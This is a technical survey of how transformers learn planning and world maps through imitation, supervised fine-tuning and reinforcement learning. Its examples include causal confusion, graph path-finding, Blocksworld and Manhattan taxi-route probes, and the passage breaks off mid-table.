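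P(prize | a) = Σ_θ P(prize | θ, a) P(θ | a) = 1.

This is right when the expert chose, because the expert's choice is evidence about θ. When the network itself chose, the correct calculation is

P(prize | do(a)) = Σ_θ P(prize | θ, a) P(θ) = ½,

where do(a) marks an action that the network set without knowing θ. The only difference is that P(θ) replaces P(θ | a), so that the choice no longer counts as evidence about the prize.

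The error can grow over several steps. Suppose couriers who know whether a parcel is in the east or the west wing move towards it with a probability of 0.9 at each step. A network trained on their routes happens to take one step east. If it treats that step as one a courier took, it gives the east wing a probability of 0.9, and after a second step east, about 0.99. But its own steps carry no information about where the parcel is, so the correct probability is still 0.5.

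An agent can avoid this by updating its beliefs on what it observes but not on its own actions. It can then pick a possible location at random according to those beliefs and act as the expert would if the parcel were there. But it has to know which variables influence which, and records of actions and outcomes alone may not reveal that. The problem does not arise if the network's input includes everything relevant that the expert knew. Ortega and colleagues also showed that supervised training can teach a network to treat its own actions correctly, but this requires feedback from an expert during training, not just a recording.

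Policies that take a goal as an input can have the same problem. Suppose a shortcut is open on half of all days, and the travellers in the data knew whether it was open. Everyone who arrived early used the shortcut. A network trained on these records and given the goal "arrive early" will always try the shortcut, because every early arrival in the data happened on a day when it was open. But the goal doesn't affect whether the shortcut is open, so the network will find it closed on half of all days.

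### Learning to experiment from records

A network can learn from records how to discover causes if the records show someone discovering them. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a network by behavioural cloning on an expert that first experimented and then used what it had found.

Each episode had five variables, A to E, with a new pattern of influences between them. The expert set each variable once and watched how the others changed. It then received a variable to maximise and chose the best intervention. In all the training episodes, D had no influence on E, even indirectly. In the test episodes, the strongest influence on E ran through D, and the network had to discover this through its own experiments.

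The network still earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the best possible ones significantly more often than they matched those of four simpler strategies. Two of these strategies relied on correlations, and another repeated whichever experiment had given the target its highest value. To succeed, the network had to intervene during the test rather than only observe.

A second experiment used ten variables, only five of which mattered in each episode, and the network received a signal marking those five. It learned to test only those five, once each, even when that set of five had not appeared in its training data.

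This is consistent with the two-box result. In the box game, the expert already knew the answer and based its choice on that knowledge, which the records left out. The expert in these experiments used only what its interventions had revealed, and the network also received those results. If the expert in the box game had to peek into a box before choosing, a network could learn to peek too, and it would win every time.

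The data therefore had to include enough interventions, with their outcomes, in each episode to identify the causes, as well as examples of the expert using the results and a variety of causal patterns. The supply of data was also unlimited, so the network never saw the same episode twice. Lampinen and colleagues point out that behavioural cloning had performed poorly in earlier work on causal learning by Kosoy and colleagues.

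Harder tasks required explanations as well. In one, objects differed in colour, shape and texture, and the network had to change objects and pick them up to discover which property earned a reward. It learned much more readily when it also had to predict sentences explaining the result of each experiment. Lampinen and colleagues gave a text version of this task to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only on next-token prediction. The prompt contained four worked examples, in which only two of the three properties ever mattered. The model could apply the strategy to the third property, but only when the examples included explanations or reasoning.

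The environments were small and tidy, with few possible experiments, and Lampinen and colleagues expect active training to produce more robust strategies in general. But their results refute the broader claim that passive learning can only pick up correlations. The record of an experiment contains causal information even for a learner that did not run the experiment.

### Many tasks in one environment

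An imitator needs demonstrations relevant to each new task, whereas a planner that has learned how the environment works might be able to reuse that knowledge across tasks. *World Action Planner* (Zhang, Huang and Du, 2026) analyses when this gives the planner an advantage.

The setting has |C| tasks with the same |S| states, |A| actions, transition probabilities and number of steps H, but different rewards. Both learners get the same number of training episodes and must decide beforehand how many to use on each task. The imitator sees an expert's states and actions but no rewards. Without an expert, the planner explores freely, estimates the transition probabilities and then plans with each task's reward function, which it is given.

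The planner needs at most about H⁵|S|²|A|/ε² episodes to come within ε of the best total reward on every task. This follows from the work of Jin and colleagues on exploration without rewards, and the number of tasks makes no difference. In the worst case, the imitator needs at least about H|S||C|/ε episodes to bring its average loss down to ε. The planner's figure is the smaller one when

|C| > H⁴|S||A| / ε, approximately.

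For the building with 16 rooms, four actions, trips of six steps and a tolerance of 0.6 (a tenth of the highest possible reward), this gives 6⁴ × 16 × 4 / 0.6, or about 138,000 tasks, although the building has only 16 possible goals. At that number of tasks, both formulas give 22 million episodes.

These figures are unrealistic as estimates because the formulas omit constant factors and logarithms, and because they compare an upper bound for the planner with a lower bound for the imitator. Far enough above the crossover, the planner provably needs fewer episodes in the imitator's worst case. Below it, the bounds don't show which learner is better, because the planner may need far fewer episodes than its upper bound. In the building, for example, the planner would have the whole map after trying each of the 48 moves once. Zhang and colleagues write that imitation is better when tasks are few,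 but their bounds do not prove this.

The worst case for the imitator is also unusual. No action ever changes the state, so giving the imitator the transition probabilities would not help it. The right action in each state is also chosen independently for every task, so demonstrations of one task are useless for the others, whereas in an ordinary building, routes to the kitchen and to the room next to it share most of their steps. The planner does better because it is given the rewards. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the same lower bound would apply to the planner if it had to learn each task's rewards separately.

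In a second theorem, neither learner knows the rewards in advance, but both are given a numerical description of each task. Zhang and colleagues construct a case where the rewards follow a simple formula but the best action changes 2|A| times as the description varies, or eight times with four actions. A policy that scores actions with a polynomial of degree three cannot switch that often, however much data it gets. A planner can learn the formula and use it to work out the best action when it has to act. This limit applies to one class of policies and may not apply to a large neural network.

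The paper's robot system combines a commercial vision-language model, which proposes movements, with a learned video model that predicts their results. The vision-language model uses the predictions to correct the plan and pick the most promising option. Zhang and colleagues compared the system with π0.5, a robot policy trained by imitation, and with a version of their planner that acted without the predictions.

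| Success rate (per cent) | Two familiar tasks in sequence | New layouts | New tasks in simulation | New tasks on a real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 9.6 | 1.7 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| Planner without predictions | 42.0 | 37.7 | 40.0 | 10.0 |
| Full system | 72.0 | 82.0 | 78.0 | 65.0 |

The imitation policies often completed the first of two familiar tasks and then stopped, because no demonstration had shown how to get from the end of one to the start of the next. When objects had moved, the policies often reached for the old positions. The full system differs from π0.5 in many ways, so the gap between them does not measure the value of a world model. The planner without predictions is a fairer comparison, and it accounts for about half of the improvement on the sequences of two tasks. The real-robot figures come from only 40 trials. Before those trials, the video model's only training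 on the new tasks came from ten failed attempts to put a can in a basket.

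## Theory: finding paths on a graph by supervised learning, policy gradient and Q-learning

A graph, which is a set of nodes connected by edges, can represent many planning problems. Each node is a situation, each edge is a possible step, and a plan is a path from a start node to a target node. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses graphs to compare supervised fine-tuning with two kinds of reinforcement learning. All three methods train the same small transformer on the same graph, which makes it possible to work out mathematically what each one converges to.

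### The ALPINE model

Wang, Shen and colleagues had already analysed supervised learning in this setting in *ALPINE* (2024). Each training sequence names a start, a target and then a path between them, so a trip from A to D through B and C becomes "A D A B C D". In a test, the network reads only "A D" and has to write a valid path. The input does not describe the graph, so the network has to store it in its parameters.

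An ideal path-finder needs two tables. The adjacency table lists the nodes one step from the current node, and the reachability table lists the nodes from which the target can be reached. Any node that appears in both is a valid next step. *ALPINE* proved that a transformer with one layer and one attention head, the component that brings in information from earlier tokens, can hold both tables. It then studied what gradient descent stores in a simplified version of this transformer, which gives each possible next node k the score

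score(k) = M[current, k] + V[target, k].

The softmax function turns these scores, called logits, into probabilities proportional to exp(score). Training keeps lowering the entries of M for edges that no training path used and, for each target, the entries of V for nodes that never came after the start on a training path to that target. M therefore comes to resemble the adjacency table, and V the reachability table. The Manhattan taxi network similarly kept legal turns separate from the direction of the destination.

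V has gaps that more training does not fill. Suppose one training path runs A–B–C and another runs C–D–E. A person could join them to travel from A to E. But no training path to E passes through B, so B scores no higher in V than a dead end does. At A, the network has to choose between B and D, but B has no recorded link to E and D is not adjacent to A.

In experiments on graphs of 100 to 500 nodes, accuracy was usually much lower for pairs that required joining several path segments in this way. The same gap appeared in transformers with six layers and six heads, so using a single layer does not fully explain it.

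### What supervised fine-tuning converges to

For the later comparison, Wang and colleagues used a random graph of 100 nodes in which each possible edge exists with a probability of 0.15. The training set contained about 20 per cent of the node pairs connected by a path, with ten paths per pair generated by random walks. They trained a transformer with one layer and one head, first with SFT and then with reinforcement learning on the same pairs. Neither stage included the test pairs, but the graph stayed the same, so the experiment measures generalisation only to new start–goal pairs.

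The theory assumes that the logits depend only on the target and the current node, in any way whatever. Let N(i, j, k) be the number of times that the training paths to target i step from node j to node k. Theorem 3.1 states that the best solution for SFT is

P(k | i, j) = N(i, j, k) / Σ_k′ N(i, j, k′).

If three next nodes are valid and the data contain 6, 4 and 0 steps to them, the model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0. The third node is as valid as the others, but the loss penalises any probability the model gives it. If a target and a current node never occur together in the data, the loss does not constrain the model's output for that pair.

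Wang and colleagues conclude that SFT memorises which nodes occur together. They offer this to explain the first half of the slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes", from Chu and colleagues' comparison of language models. *CARL* (2026) found RL more effective than SFT on planning benchmarks and suggests a similar cause. The benchmarks often provide only one of several valid solutions, so a model may memorise that one. But the reference answers also tend to leave out the intermediate reasoning, which is another possible reason SFT did worse.

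### Policy gradient as training on one's own successes

Policy gradient is the basic method behind most reinforcement learning of language models. The model generates a path, receives a reward R, and changes its parameters to lower the loss

−R Σ log q(step),

where q(step) is the probability it gave to each step it took. If R is 1 for a correct path and 0 for an incorrect one, the incorrect paths drop out of the sum. What remains is the cross-entropy loss on the correct paths. Theorem 4.1 states this result: without further terms, policy gradient is the same as SFT on the correct paths that the model has just generated. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) proves a matching result for the direction of the update. If 20 of 100 generated answers are correct, the policy-gradient step is one fifth as large as an SFT step on those 20, but points the same way.

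The loss therefore cannot explain why one method does better than the other. SFT trains repeatedly on the same ten paths per pair, while policy gradient trains on a new batch each time, which can include correct paths missing from the original data. In experiments that started both methods from the same fine-tuned model, further SFT on the original data steadily lowered accuracy on the test pairs, while policy gradient raised it. Of the four factors that separate passive from goal-directed training, the important ones here are who chooses the data and how much the data cover.

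### Where the new paths come from

This explanation has a gap because, at the exact optimum of Theorem 3.1, the third node in the example has probability zero, so policy gradient would never sample or reward it.

The difficulty extends beyond a single node. Every step in the SFT data is valid, so a model at this optimum already reaches the target on every training pair, using only steps that occurred with that target. Policy gradient would correct no errors and discover no new steps. It would also leave the logits unchanged for any combination of target and current node missing from the data. The theory therefore implies that policy gradient could not improve accuracy on new pairs.

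The improvement in the experiments must come from the ways a real transformer departs from this optimum. Softmax probabilities do not reach exactly zero in finite training, so a model still occasionally takes unseen steps. A transformer also shares parameters between combinations, as the additive formula in *ALPINE* illustrates.

Suppose there are two targets and two current nodes, and nodes a and b are valid next steps in all four combinations. The data contain ten examples of each combination. In three combinations, five examples go to a and five to b, but in the fourth, all ten go to a. A model with separate logits for every combination gives b a probability of zero in the fourth. With additive logits, the best fit gives b 14 per cent there, because b was common with the same target and from the same current node in the other combinations. Policy gradient training would soon sample b and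 reward it. The additive formula was a good approximation to the trained one-layer transformers in ALPINE, so such sharing probably matters in practice.

The SFT data also affect how much is left for RL to discover. *TailSFT* (2026) uses graphs with 2^k valid paths between start and target. In the pretraining data, the path is picked at random from these, while the fine-tuning data always use the same path for a given graph. With k = 10, a model that fitted the fine-tuning data exactly would lose 1,023 of its 1,024 paths. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) similarly says that RL might raise a language model's success rate from 10 per cent to 80, but that at 0 per cent every reward is zero, so there is nothing to learn from.

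### Why policy gradient settles on one path

Policy gradient without added terms eventually reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training pairs. Wang and colleagues measured diversity by sampling 100 answers for each pair and counting the distinct correct paths. This number kept falling, even after accuracy was perfect, until the model produced only one path per pair. When diversity became low, accuracy on the test pairs began to fall too.

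Part of the collapse begins while the model still makes mistakes. Suppose two valid next nodes, which always lead to success, have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, and an invalid one, which always fails, has 0.2. The expected update to each logit is proportional to the node's probability times the difference between its success rate and the average, which is 0.8. The valid nodes' logits therefore rise in proportion to 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 and 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. Although both nodes always succeed, the more probable one gains more because the model samples it more often.

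Once the model makes no mistakes, this systematic advantage disappears, and further changes depend on which paths it happens to sample. Suppose two valid nodes each have a probability of 0.5, and the model samples one path per update with a step size of 1. The sampled node's probability rises to 0.73 and the other's falls to 0.27. The next update may reverse this, but the favoured node now has a 73 per cent chance of being sampled again. The average change in each logit is zero, but the fluctuations still push the probabilities apart because softmax is nonlinear.

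Theorem 4.3 makes this precise with the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(U ‖ q) = Σ_k U(k) log [U(k) / q(k)].

Here U gives all valid next nodes the same probability, and q is the model's distribution. By the theorem, at perfect accuracy, the expected divergence never decreases from one update to the next. Because this part of the collapse comes from random sampling, averaging each update over more paths should slow it.

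The reward does not prevent either process. Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that infinitely many distributions earn the maximum reward when every correct answer earns a reward of 1. A model that always takes the same correct path therefore scores as well as one that uses all the correct paths. One path is enough in a fixed graph, but if one of its edges were removed, a model that had kept several paths would be better placed to recover.

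### What the KL penalty preserves

The usual remedy is to penalise the model for moving away from the base model, the one that SFT produced. The penalty is the KL divergence between the two, multiplied by a weight λ. Theorem 4.4 describes where training can settle. For a given target and current node, each next node k either has a probability of zero or satisfies

q(k) ∝ q_base(k) exp(p(k) / λ),

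where p(k) is the probability that a path with this step is valid. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same exponential formula for the best distribution over whole answers. The table applies it to the earlier example, with p equal to 1 for the two valid nodes and 0 for the invalid one.

| | First valid node | Second valid node | Invalid node |
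|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| λ = 1 | 0.572 | 0.343 | 0.084 |
| λ = 0.5 | 0.605 | 0.363 | 0.033 |
| λ = 0.1 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.000 |

The two valid nodes stay in the ratio 5 to 3 throughout. As λ approaches zero, the result approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, the base model with all invalid answers removed. The penalty preserves the base model's relative probabilities among valid nodes, even when they are bad. A valid node that was 600 times less likely than another remains 600 times less likely, and a node with zero probability stays at zero.

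In this example, a small λ barely reduces accuracy and does not reduce diversity. In the experiments, however, a larger λ gave more diversity and lower training accuracy. One likely reason is that valid nodes rarely have exactly the same p. If the model makes slightly more mistakes after one of them, a small λ magnifies the difference. With λ = 0.0001, a gap of 0.001 in the chance of success multiplies the odds between two nodes by e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

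*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves more generally that, for any fixed KL penalty, the optimum puts nearly all the probability on the best strategy if its reward exceeds the second-best strategy's by enough relative to the penalty's weight. The theorem does not apply to strategies with exactly equal rewards. For those, *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) proposes dropping the KL term and redistributing the updates among correct answers to make their probabilities more equal.

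In another experiment, Wang and colleagues included pairs in the RL stage that SFT had not covered. Policy gradient learned these new pairs much better with no penalty or with λ = 0.0001 than with stronger penalties. Without a penalty, though, it gradually forgot pairs from the SFT stage that RL did not revisit. A weight of 0.0001 gave the best balance, including on pairs that neither stage covered.

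### Q-learning and the choice of reward

Q-learning estimates the value of each possible step and then prefers steps with high values. Wang and colleagues used the transformer's logits as these estimates. After a step from j to k on the way to target i, training moves the logit towards

reward + max_k′ f(i, k)[k′],

the reward for the step plus the value of the best step that can follow. Because the rule takes the best following step, whatever the model actually did next, it also works with off-policy data.

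When the model was rewarded only for reaching the target by an entirely valid path, accuracy fell almost to zero on both training and test pairs. For any step that does not end at the target, the reward is zero and the rest of the formula depends on k but not on j, so an impossible jump to k gets the same value as a legal step to k. Because the model also explores such jumps, all the values for a given target converge to the same number (Theorem 5.1).

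The theorem relies on the assumption that the logits depend only on the target and the current node. An illegal step forfeits the final reward, but these logits are the same whether or not an earlier step was illegal. A model that used its whole path as input could in principle distinguish a path with an illegal step from a valid one, so the theorem does not rule out Q-learning from outcomes in general.

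Wang and colleagues then gave a reward of 1 for arriving at the target and a penalty of 1 for every step along an edge that doesn't exist. With these process rewards, and provided that training keeps trying every step, the values converge to three levels:

- 1 for an existing edge to a node from which the target can be reached
- 0 for an existing edge to a dead end, or an impossible jump to a useful node
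- −1 for an impossible jump to a dead end

With process rewards, Q-learning ends up giving all valid next nodes the same value, so it doesn't come to favor one of them. On the random graph, it matched policy gradient on the training pairs, did significantly better on the test pairs, and kept more diverse outputs. It did about as well when trained on paths generated by the base model as on its own paths. When the RL stage included new pairs, Q-learning learned more slowly.

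The successful version of Q-learning received feedback at every step on whether an edge existed, while policy gradient worked with only the outcome reward. Q-learning collapsed when given the outcome reward alone, so these results do not show that it is the better algorithm.

The diversity also depends on how one samples from the model. Suppose five next nodes have a value of 1 and 95 others have a value of 0. Applying softmax to these values gives a valid node only 12.5 per cent of the time. Multiplying all values by ten first (a sampling temperature of 0.1) raises this to 99.9 per cent and keeps the five valid nodes equally likely. The reported test accuracies come from greedy decoding, which always takes the node with the highest value and so produces only one path.

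The values do not measure distance either. In the building with 16 rooms, every door leads to a room from which every goal is reachable, so every door would have a value of 1. A model that chose at random among the highest values would take a random walk. A discount factor below 1 would correct this, but would also remove the longer paths that count towards diversity.

### Blocksworld

Wang and colleagues repeated part of the comparison on Blocksworld, a planning benchmark in which a model rearranges stacks of blocks. Four blocks can be arranged in 73 ways. Each arrangement is a node in a graph, and each edge is a single move. After SFT on 50,000 paths, the transformer's weights lacked some of the edges, especially rare ones, although every edge occurred in the data. Policy gradient recovered more of them, and Q-learning recovered nearly all.

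This experiment used every pair of arrangements for training, and its published results cover the learned edges, not accuracy on new pairs. It therefore confirms that RL can improve the stored graph, but doesn't show that the improvement carries over to new problems. In *ALPINE*, a similar transformer trained with SFT alone on 80 per cent of the pairs reached almost 100 per cent accuracy on the rest. None of those test pairs required the model to join separate path segments, as the difficult pairs on the random graphs had. SFT alone can therefore be enough when the training paths cover the graph well.

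### Graphs that change from one problem to the next

Attention measurements support the assumption that the logits depend mainly on the target and the current node. In the trained one-layer models, most attention went to the target, and in the two-layer models, most went to the target and the current node. On a single fixed graph, these two nodes are enough to choose a valid step. Other tasks require more information. If the path must visit every node once, the network has to keep track of the nodes already visited, and if each problem comes with a new graph, it has to read the edges from the input.

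*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) analyses a task of the latter kind. The input lists the edges of two separate chains and a starting node, and the model must name the last node of the chain that contains the starting node. The model is rewarded only for a correct final answer. Under standard complexity-theory assumptions, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve every such problem in a single step, but even a one-layer transformer can do so by writing the nodes one after another.

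A model trained with policy gradient learned to follow the chain, and the rule it learned also worked from harder starting positions than those in training. This required enough training problems that started close to the end of a chain. Without enough of them, the model barely changed for a time that grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

This is because an untrained model often jumps to an unrelated node, after which it is equally likely to finish at either end. If the probability of such a jump is 0.2 at each step, the model completes two steps without jumping 64 per cent of the time, but 20 steps only about 1 per cent of the time. On long problems, the reward is therefore almost random, whatever the model has learned about single steps.

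Ran-Milo and colleagues tested the prediction on arithmetic problems with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with about three billion parameters. On test problems of difficulty 15, accuracy was 52.9 per cent after RL on that difficulty alone and 96.2 per cent after RL on an even mixture of difficulties from 1 to 15. A mixture that stopped at 10 still gave 91.6 per cent. Training only on very simple problems did not generalise to the hard ones, so the model needed a range of difficulties.

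The proof covers a one-layer transformer whose attention has no softmax, and it assumes the model starts with a slight preference for moving forward along a chain. Unlike the fixed-graph analysis, it shows that the learned procedure also works on chains with newly arranged nodes. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the approach to trees, where the model has to choose between branches. It describes a transformer that performs a randomised depth-first search, following one branch to its end before backing up and trying another.

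## Experiments: transformers trained on random walks and on shortest paths

Theory leaves open whether gradient descent finds a map or a shortcut when either would work. Baumgartner and colleagues tested this on the grid of 16 rooms with three transformers, all built like GPT-2 small, an early language model with 124 million parameters. The rooms had new two-letter names in every training example, so a network had to infer the layout from the walk in that example, written in the form "ab EAST cd SOUTH ef".

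### Three networks on a four-by-four grid

The Foraging model learned to predict random walks of 120 steps, and every direction and room name counted towards its loss. The two shortest-path models took as input a walk through the grid, followed by a start and a goal, and learned to output a shortest path between the two. Only that path counted towards their loss. One, the Hamiltonian model, received walks that visited each of the 16 rooms exactly once. The other, a hybrid, started from the trained Hamiltonian model and trained further with random walks of 10 to 50 steps as input, which always included every room that a shortest path could pass through.

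On a five-by-five grid, larger than any in training, the Foraging model produced a valid next step 98.3 per cent of the time. Its accuracy was perfect after two or three steps of a walk, fell to 71 per cent at around 11 steps, and rose above 96 per cent beyond 30. Early in a walk, the model tended to predict a step back the way it had come, which is always legal and leads to a room whose name has already appeared. Baumgartner and colleagues think the dip occurs as the model switches from this simple rule to a map it is building. But part of the dip may occur simply because much of the grid is still unvisited after 11 steps, and no network could name a room that hasn't appeared yet.

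The Hamiltonian model solved its own task perfectly but scored zero when the walk had any other length. On the larger grid, it found 3.6 per cent of the routes between opposite edges, which need four moves in the same direction. The hybrid scored above 97 per cent for walks of 10 to 50 steps. It solved 42.2 per cent of problems on five-by-five grids and 17.4 per cent on six-by-six grids. It found 78 per cent of the routes between opposite edges, but only 28.6 per cent of routes of seven or eight moves, which are longer than any in its training.

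A linear probe predicted each room's coordinates from the Foraging model's activity at the room's name. The probe's R², where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than guessing the average, rose from 0.15 in the first of the 12 layers to 0.93 in the eighth. In the last two layers, the rooms regrouped by their exits. Each corner formed its own cluster, the other outer rooms formed four clusters, and the four middle rooms formed one. Predicting the next direction requires distinguishing these nine groups.

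To find the layer at which the map becomes usable, Baumgartner and colleagues had the Foraging model predict the room that closes a loop. They erased its activity at every direction word except the last as that activity entered a chosen layer, leaving the room names intact. For loops of 4 to 12 moves, accuracy was near zero when they erased the activity in early layers and 100 per cent when they erased it at layer 8 or later. By then, the model had moved the information it needed from the direction words to other positions. Simple back-and-forth moves needed only the first two layers, where several attention heads attend to the room before last.

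In the shortest-path models, the same erasure made the paths less accurate throughout the network, and the damage shrank only gradually from layer to layer. The hybrid showed the same pattern, although it generalised better. Baumgartner and colleagues conclude that these models keep recalculating position from the directions and never consolidate it into a map.

### What changed besides the routes

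The models also differed in their loss. The Foraging model was scored on the words of its walks, so knowing its position lowered its loss whenever a walk returned to an old room. The shortest-path models had to extract the layout from a walk whose words were never scored. Scoring the Hamiltonian walks would have added little, because they never revisit a room.

The hybrid does not separate the effect of the data from that of the loss. Its training included random walks only as input excluded from the loss, and only after the Hamiltonian model had already learned a solution. It would help to train one model from the start to produce shortest paths from random walks, and another in the same way but with the loss also applied to the walks.

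The Foraging model also trained on about five times as many scored rooms. Two passes through a million walks gave it 240 million, while 12 passes through a million shortest paths, which average about four rooms on this grid, gave the Hamiltonian model roughly 48 million. The Hamiltonian model may also have failed on walks of other lengths mainly because the start and goal had always appeared at the same point in its input, rather than because of how it represented space.

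The behavioural tests differed between models. The Foraging model only had to continue a walk with legal moves, and in a middle room every direction is legal. The shortest-path models had to write an entire optimal route. Because the Foraging model was not tested on finding routes, its 98.3 per cent and the hybrid's 42.2 per cent on the larger grid do not show which of them plans better.

The internal evidence has similar gaps. Baumgartner and colleagues report coordinate probe results only for the Foraging model. For the others, they plotted the few directions in which activity varied most, which would not show a map stored in other directions. The erasure test used loops for one model and complete routes for the others. If each route recovered sharply but at a different layer, the average would still rise gradually. A model could also store a good map in its activity at the direction words,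 and erasing that activity would destroy the map.

The experiment shows that next-step prediction on long random walks can produce a map with coordinates. It is less clear whether imitating efficient routes prevents such a map from forming. None of the models was trained with reinforcement learning.

### One loss and three kinds of taxi route

An earlier experiment kept the loss the same and changed only the training routes. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on taxi rides through a fixed map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence contained a ride's origin and destination, followed by a series of compass directions, and the transformers learned to predict the next token.

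In one dataset, the rides followed the shortest routes between places where real taxis had picked up and dropped off passengers. A second, noisy version randomly increased the street lengths before finding the shortest routes, to mimic the effect of traffic, and repeated this 50 times to produce more varied routes. The third dataset consisted of random walks of up to 100 moves from randomly chosen intersections, with each walk's endpoint listed as its destination.

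All three networks wrote legal routes for at least 96 per cent of new origin-destination pairs. The shortest-path network found the shortest route for 97 per cent of these pairs. A probe recovered the taxi's current intersection in at least 91 per cent of cases, and the next move the networks predicted as most probable was almost always legal.

Vafa and colleagues argue that checking whether a network predicts legal next moves is a weak test. Suppose two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs, until the board is full. A network that ignores the board and gives every column a probability of one seventh will still predict legal moves in more than 99 per cent of positions, because columns rarely fill up before the end of the game.

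Their own tests use longer continuations, and count a continuation as allowed if the network gives every move in it a probability above 1 per cent. The compression test takes two routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination, and checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes two different situations and checks whether the network allows the continuations that are legal in one but not in the other. The random-walk network scored 0.50 for compression and 1.00 for the share of distinguishing continuations it found. The shortest-path network scored 0.10 and 0.20, and the noisy version scored 0.05 and 0.24.

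These tests favour random walks for a reason unrelated to the quality of the map. A perfect planner heading south-east would give almost no probability to moves north-west, although many of them are legal, so it would miss many of the distinguishing continuations even with a perfect map. A network that imitates random walks should give some probability to every legal move, as the distinction test requires.

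Detours are a fairer test, because an illegal move is a mistake whatever the network was trained to do. Vafa and colleagues replaced some of each network's moves with randomly chosen legal ones that kept the destination reachable. The table shows the share of rides the networks completed legally.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of moves replaced | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
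| Noisy shortest paths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The rides in the shortest-path data have about 38 moves on average. With 1 per cent of moves replaced, just under a third of rides of that length contain a detour, and the shortest-path network's success rate fell by 30 percentage points. A single detour therefore probably ruined most of the rides that contained one. Imitation theory predicts this weakness when the training data, unlike random walks, contains no recoveries from wrong turns.

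Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast in the board game Othello, where they tested one network trained on championship games and another trained on synthetic games. When they replaced 10 per cent of the networks' moves with random legal ones, the championship network finished 5 per cent of its games legally and the synthetic network finished 97 per cent.

Even the random-walk network's routes did not produce an accurate map of Manhattan. Vafa and colleagues collected its routes between 6,400 pairs of intersections and drew a map from them, adding a street wherever a route required one that didn't exist. The resulting map contained streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. When they instead added random errors to correct routes, at the same rate as the network's errors, the reconstructed map looked much more like Manhattan. They concluded that occasional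 mistakes in following a coherent map could not explain the network's errors.

### A faithful map and a lost taxi

Beckmann and colleagues looked inside the same random-walk network in 2026 and reached a different conclusion. They could read off almost every intersection, and they also found the streets between them. They trained one probe for each direction of travel to predict which intersection a move would lead to. The probes were right for 89.2 per cent of moves from intersections they had not seen in training.

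They also showed that the network uses this information. For each intersection, they computed the network's average activity when the taxi was there. They then subtracted the average for the taxi's true position from the network's activity and added the average for another intersection, one move from the destination. With this edit, the network chose the move that would have reached the destination from that other intersection in 93 per cent of 200 test scenes, compared with none without the edit.

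Beckmann and colleagues trace the illegal moves to the way the network stores the map. The network stores 4,516 intersection patterns in 1,600 dimensions, so the patterns overlap, which is called superposition. The pattern for the true intersection usually dominates, but if it weakens while other activity grows, the pattern for a wrong intersection can take over. The network may then choose a move that is legal there but impossible where the taxi is.

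Most of these errors occur late in a ride when the destination is still far away. Random walks rarely produce such situations, because they tend to end near where they began. The destination was typically nine moves from the origin in the training rides, compared with 32 in the routes that Vafa and colleagues used to draw the map. In these longer rides, situations with at least 60 moves made and at least 20 still to go made up only 5.4 per cent of all situations but accounted for 57.4 per cent of the departures from the street network. Such situations make up 0.1 per cent of the training distribution.

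The compression test has a similar problem. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which failed the test, and found that the network had located the taxi correctly at the end of every route. When they moved the destination further away without changing the routes, the average score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. The score therefore depended on the difficulty of the rest of the ride. The score can also be high for a network that can hardly navigate. A smaller network scored 0.40 after 200 training updates, when 98 per cent of its rides still left the streets, and 0.52 when it had finished training.

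If the network fails because it loses its place, restoring its position should help. Beckmann and colleagues did this by adding the correct intersection's pattern after every move. The share of ordinary test rides that stayed on the streets rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, which removed about two thirds of the failures. On detour rides, where a program kept forcing the least likely legal move, the share rose only from 63.1 to 71.9 per cent, which removed about a quarter. Losing its place explains much of the network's trouble, but this repair did not prevent most of the detour failures.

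The two accounts are compatible, because Vafa and colleagues asked whether the network's routes fit a single map, while Beckmann and colleagues asked whether the network contains a map and uses it. The behavioural failures are real and matter to anyone who wants directions, but they aren't good evidence that the network lacks a map.

*What has a foundation model found?* (2025), a follow-up by Vafa, Chang and colleagues, tested models' inductive bias by examining how they transfer to new tasks with the same underlying structure. According to Beckmann and colleagues, the study found that sequence models tend to group situations that allow the same next moves, and was critical of this. The Manhattan network does this too. For 91 per cent of intersections, its pattern is closest to the average for intersections with the same legal moves. But the network can still tell individual intersections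 apart, and the grouping limits the harm from confusing two of them, since the next move is often legal at both. The Foraging model represented rooms' coordinates in earlier layers, then grouped rooms by their exits in its last layers. Grouping by legal moves is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a map.

### The same measurements after efficient routes

Beckmann and colleagues also applied their measurements to the networks trained on efficient routes. The table lists the share of intersections that they could identify with at least 90 per cent accuracy, and the share of moves whose destinations the street probes predicted correctly. For the "compass error", they set the network's internal signal for the direction of the goal and measured how far the taxi's actual direction of travel differed from it. A random direction would give an error of 90°. The last column gives the success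 rate on rides with forced detours.

| Training | Parameters or width | Tokens seen | Intersections | Streets | Compass error | Detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 89 million | Not reported | 12.7% | 23.5% | 25.8° | 0.0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.5 billion | 8.4 billion | 17.1% | 12.2% | 23.2° | 0.2% |
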